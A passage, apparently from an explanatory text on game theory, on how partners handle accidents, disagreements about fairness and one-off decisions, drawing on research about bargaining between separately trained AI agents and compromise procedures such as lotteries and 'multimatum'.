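Ignoring the skipped turn encourages more cheating. Crowding the good spot forever deters cheating, but if accidents happen on 5% of days, cooperation will last only 20 days on average. If Bob's turn stays due, the pair loses no more than if they ignored the accident, and deliberate cheating is still unprofitable.

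Like Lau and Mui's return to the opening contest, this mild response works for the same discount factors as permanent punishment, so δ again has to be at least 1/7. Ann doesn't need to know why Bob skipped his turn, because she responds the same way to a mistake and to cheating. She can even excuse skipped turns at random, and Bob still does better by yielding on time as long as she excuses fewer than about 70% of them.

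Harsher responses are still useful when a partner can hide most cheating, because the punishment for the few detected cases has to make up for those that go undetected. Keeping the turn due works only if both players agree whose turn it is. If Bob sincerely believes that the storm entitles him to another good turn, he and Ann will each wait for the other to yield.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

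The students in Arizona who argued over equal turns and equal money had the same problem. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied it in AI agents that different companies might train separately. In one of their games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each.

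Payoffs of 4 and 1 give the highest total, while 2 and 2 is best for the worse-off player. Choosing between them with a coin toss gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest Nash product. All three outcomes are efficient, and each follows from a principle that treats the players impartially. In the 10/7 game, by contrast, a fair coin toss satisfies all these principles.

Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, in which an agent takes its partner's learning into account, and others with a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen fairness principle and punishes departures from it. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so. In games like the one above, they did somewhat worse even when they had the same principle, and much worse when they had different ones. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the tit-for-tat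 agents sometimes mistook a partner's different principle for cheating and punished it.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable principles instead of just one. If its partner's behaviour fits another principle in the set, an agent chooses again from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles in its set. Agents whose sets shared at least one principle overcame their disagreement and came close to efficient outcomes.

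However, the flexible agents were easy to exploit. In the example, if player 2 would accept either the highest total or an equal split, but player 1 insists on the highest total, player 2 gets 1 instead of 2. The companies therefore face another Battle of the Sexes when they choose their agents' principles. Each has a reason to give its agent a narrow set, but if both do so, the agents may fail to agree.

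An agent can limit its losses by refusing outcomes that no impartial principle supports. If one outcome gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11, Stastny and colleagues consider it unreasonable for player 2 to insist on the second. That outcome has a lower total payoff, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with less.

An older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, allows unfair deals but makes sure nobody profits from demanding them. Suppose two players get 8 each if they don't cooperate. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. You might accept 10 for yourself and 11 for them. You both get less than you think is fair, and each of you gets 1 point less than if you had accepted the other's split. Together you lose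 3 of the 24 points, compared with 8 if you refused to cooperate. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

An agent can get the same effect by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If player 1 in Stastny and colleagues' game insists on 4 for itself and 1 for player 2, player 2 can accept slightly less than half the time. Player 1 then averages just under 2, so it gains nothing by insisting. Player 2 averages about 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by always refusing but less than the 1 it would get by always accepting. If player 1 insists because it sincerely believes in maximising the total, both lose a great deal.

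DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for a way to reduce this loss without giving up bargaining power. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One time slot gives their users payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both users get nothing.

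The researchers propose that each assistant keep its original demand but add a clause saying that if the demands clash and the other assistant has the same clause, both will switch to the third slot. The clause takes effect only when the alternative is worse, and even then it gives each user no more than the least they could get from any efficient agreement, so it gives neither side much incentive to bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each is at least as well off with such a clause as without it.

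In a version of the 10/7 game that allowed any mixture of outcomes, this would guarantee each player 7 instead of the 0 they get after a clash. But it cannot guarantee the 8.5 they would get by taking turns, because they may still disagree about how to share the rest. The proof also assumes that each program can read the other's code and that nobody treats a willingness to renegotiate as weakness.

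Current language models seldom reach deals that are both efficient and fair. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached an efficient deal in 21.2% of 160 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but only about 8% of each model's deals met both criteria.

### Decisions that happen only once

A couple with careers in different cities may have to choose one place to live permanently. The partner who gives way cannot expect a turn in the city they prefer next year, and cannot take the concession back if the other breaks a promise. The couple also cannot divide the move into a series of small concessions.

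If the partners can transfer money or other benefits, the one who gets the better city can compensate the other. A promise of later support is weaker than savings transferred before the move, because the partner who gave up a job has less to bargain with afterward. Compensation also brings back an incentive for the recipient to exaggerate the loss.

The couple can also pair the move with a decision that matters more to the partner who gives way on the move, such as whether to have a second child or who will cut back on work. This is the trade between Ann and Bob at the start of this section, applied to two irreversible decisions.

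When two sides have nothing to trade, a lottery can give each a fair chance, although one will still lose. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a lottery that could replace a war over territory, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each side, each would lose 20 by fighting, and A would win the war 60% of the time. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B on average, while the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. But if B loses the lottery, it can still start the war and expect to gain 20. The lottery therefore needs some way to bind the loser, such as handing the territory to a third party before the draw.

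Two sides may not need money or chance to reach a compromise if there are many options between their favourites. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) propose a procedure for two people who have to choose a single policy. The first person proposes a set of policies. The second either picks one of them or replies with another set at least as large, from which the first must choose.

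Suppose policies are numbered from 0 to 100, and the first person prefers lower numbers while the second prefers higher ones. If the first offers only 0 to 30, the second can reply with 70 to 100, and the first has to settle for 70. If the first offers 0 to 50, the second can do no better than 50, which both people prefer to half of the possible policies.

The procedure measures how good a policy is for someone by the share of other policies that person likes less. It therefore needs no money, but the result depends on how the parties draw up and weigh the list of options. Adding many policies near one end would move the compromise. A couple choosing between only two cities has no option in between.
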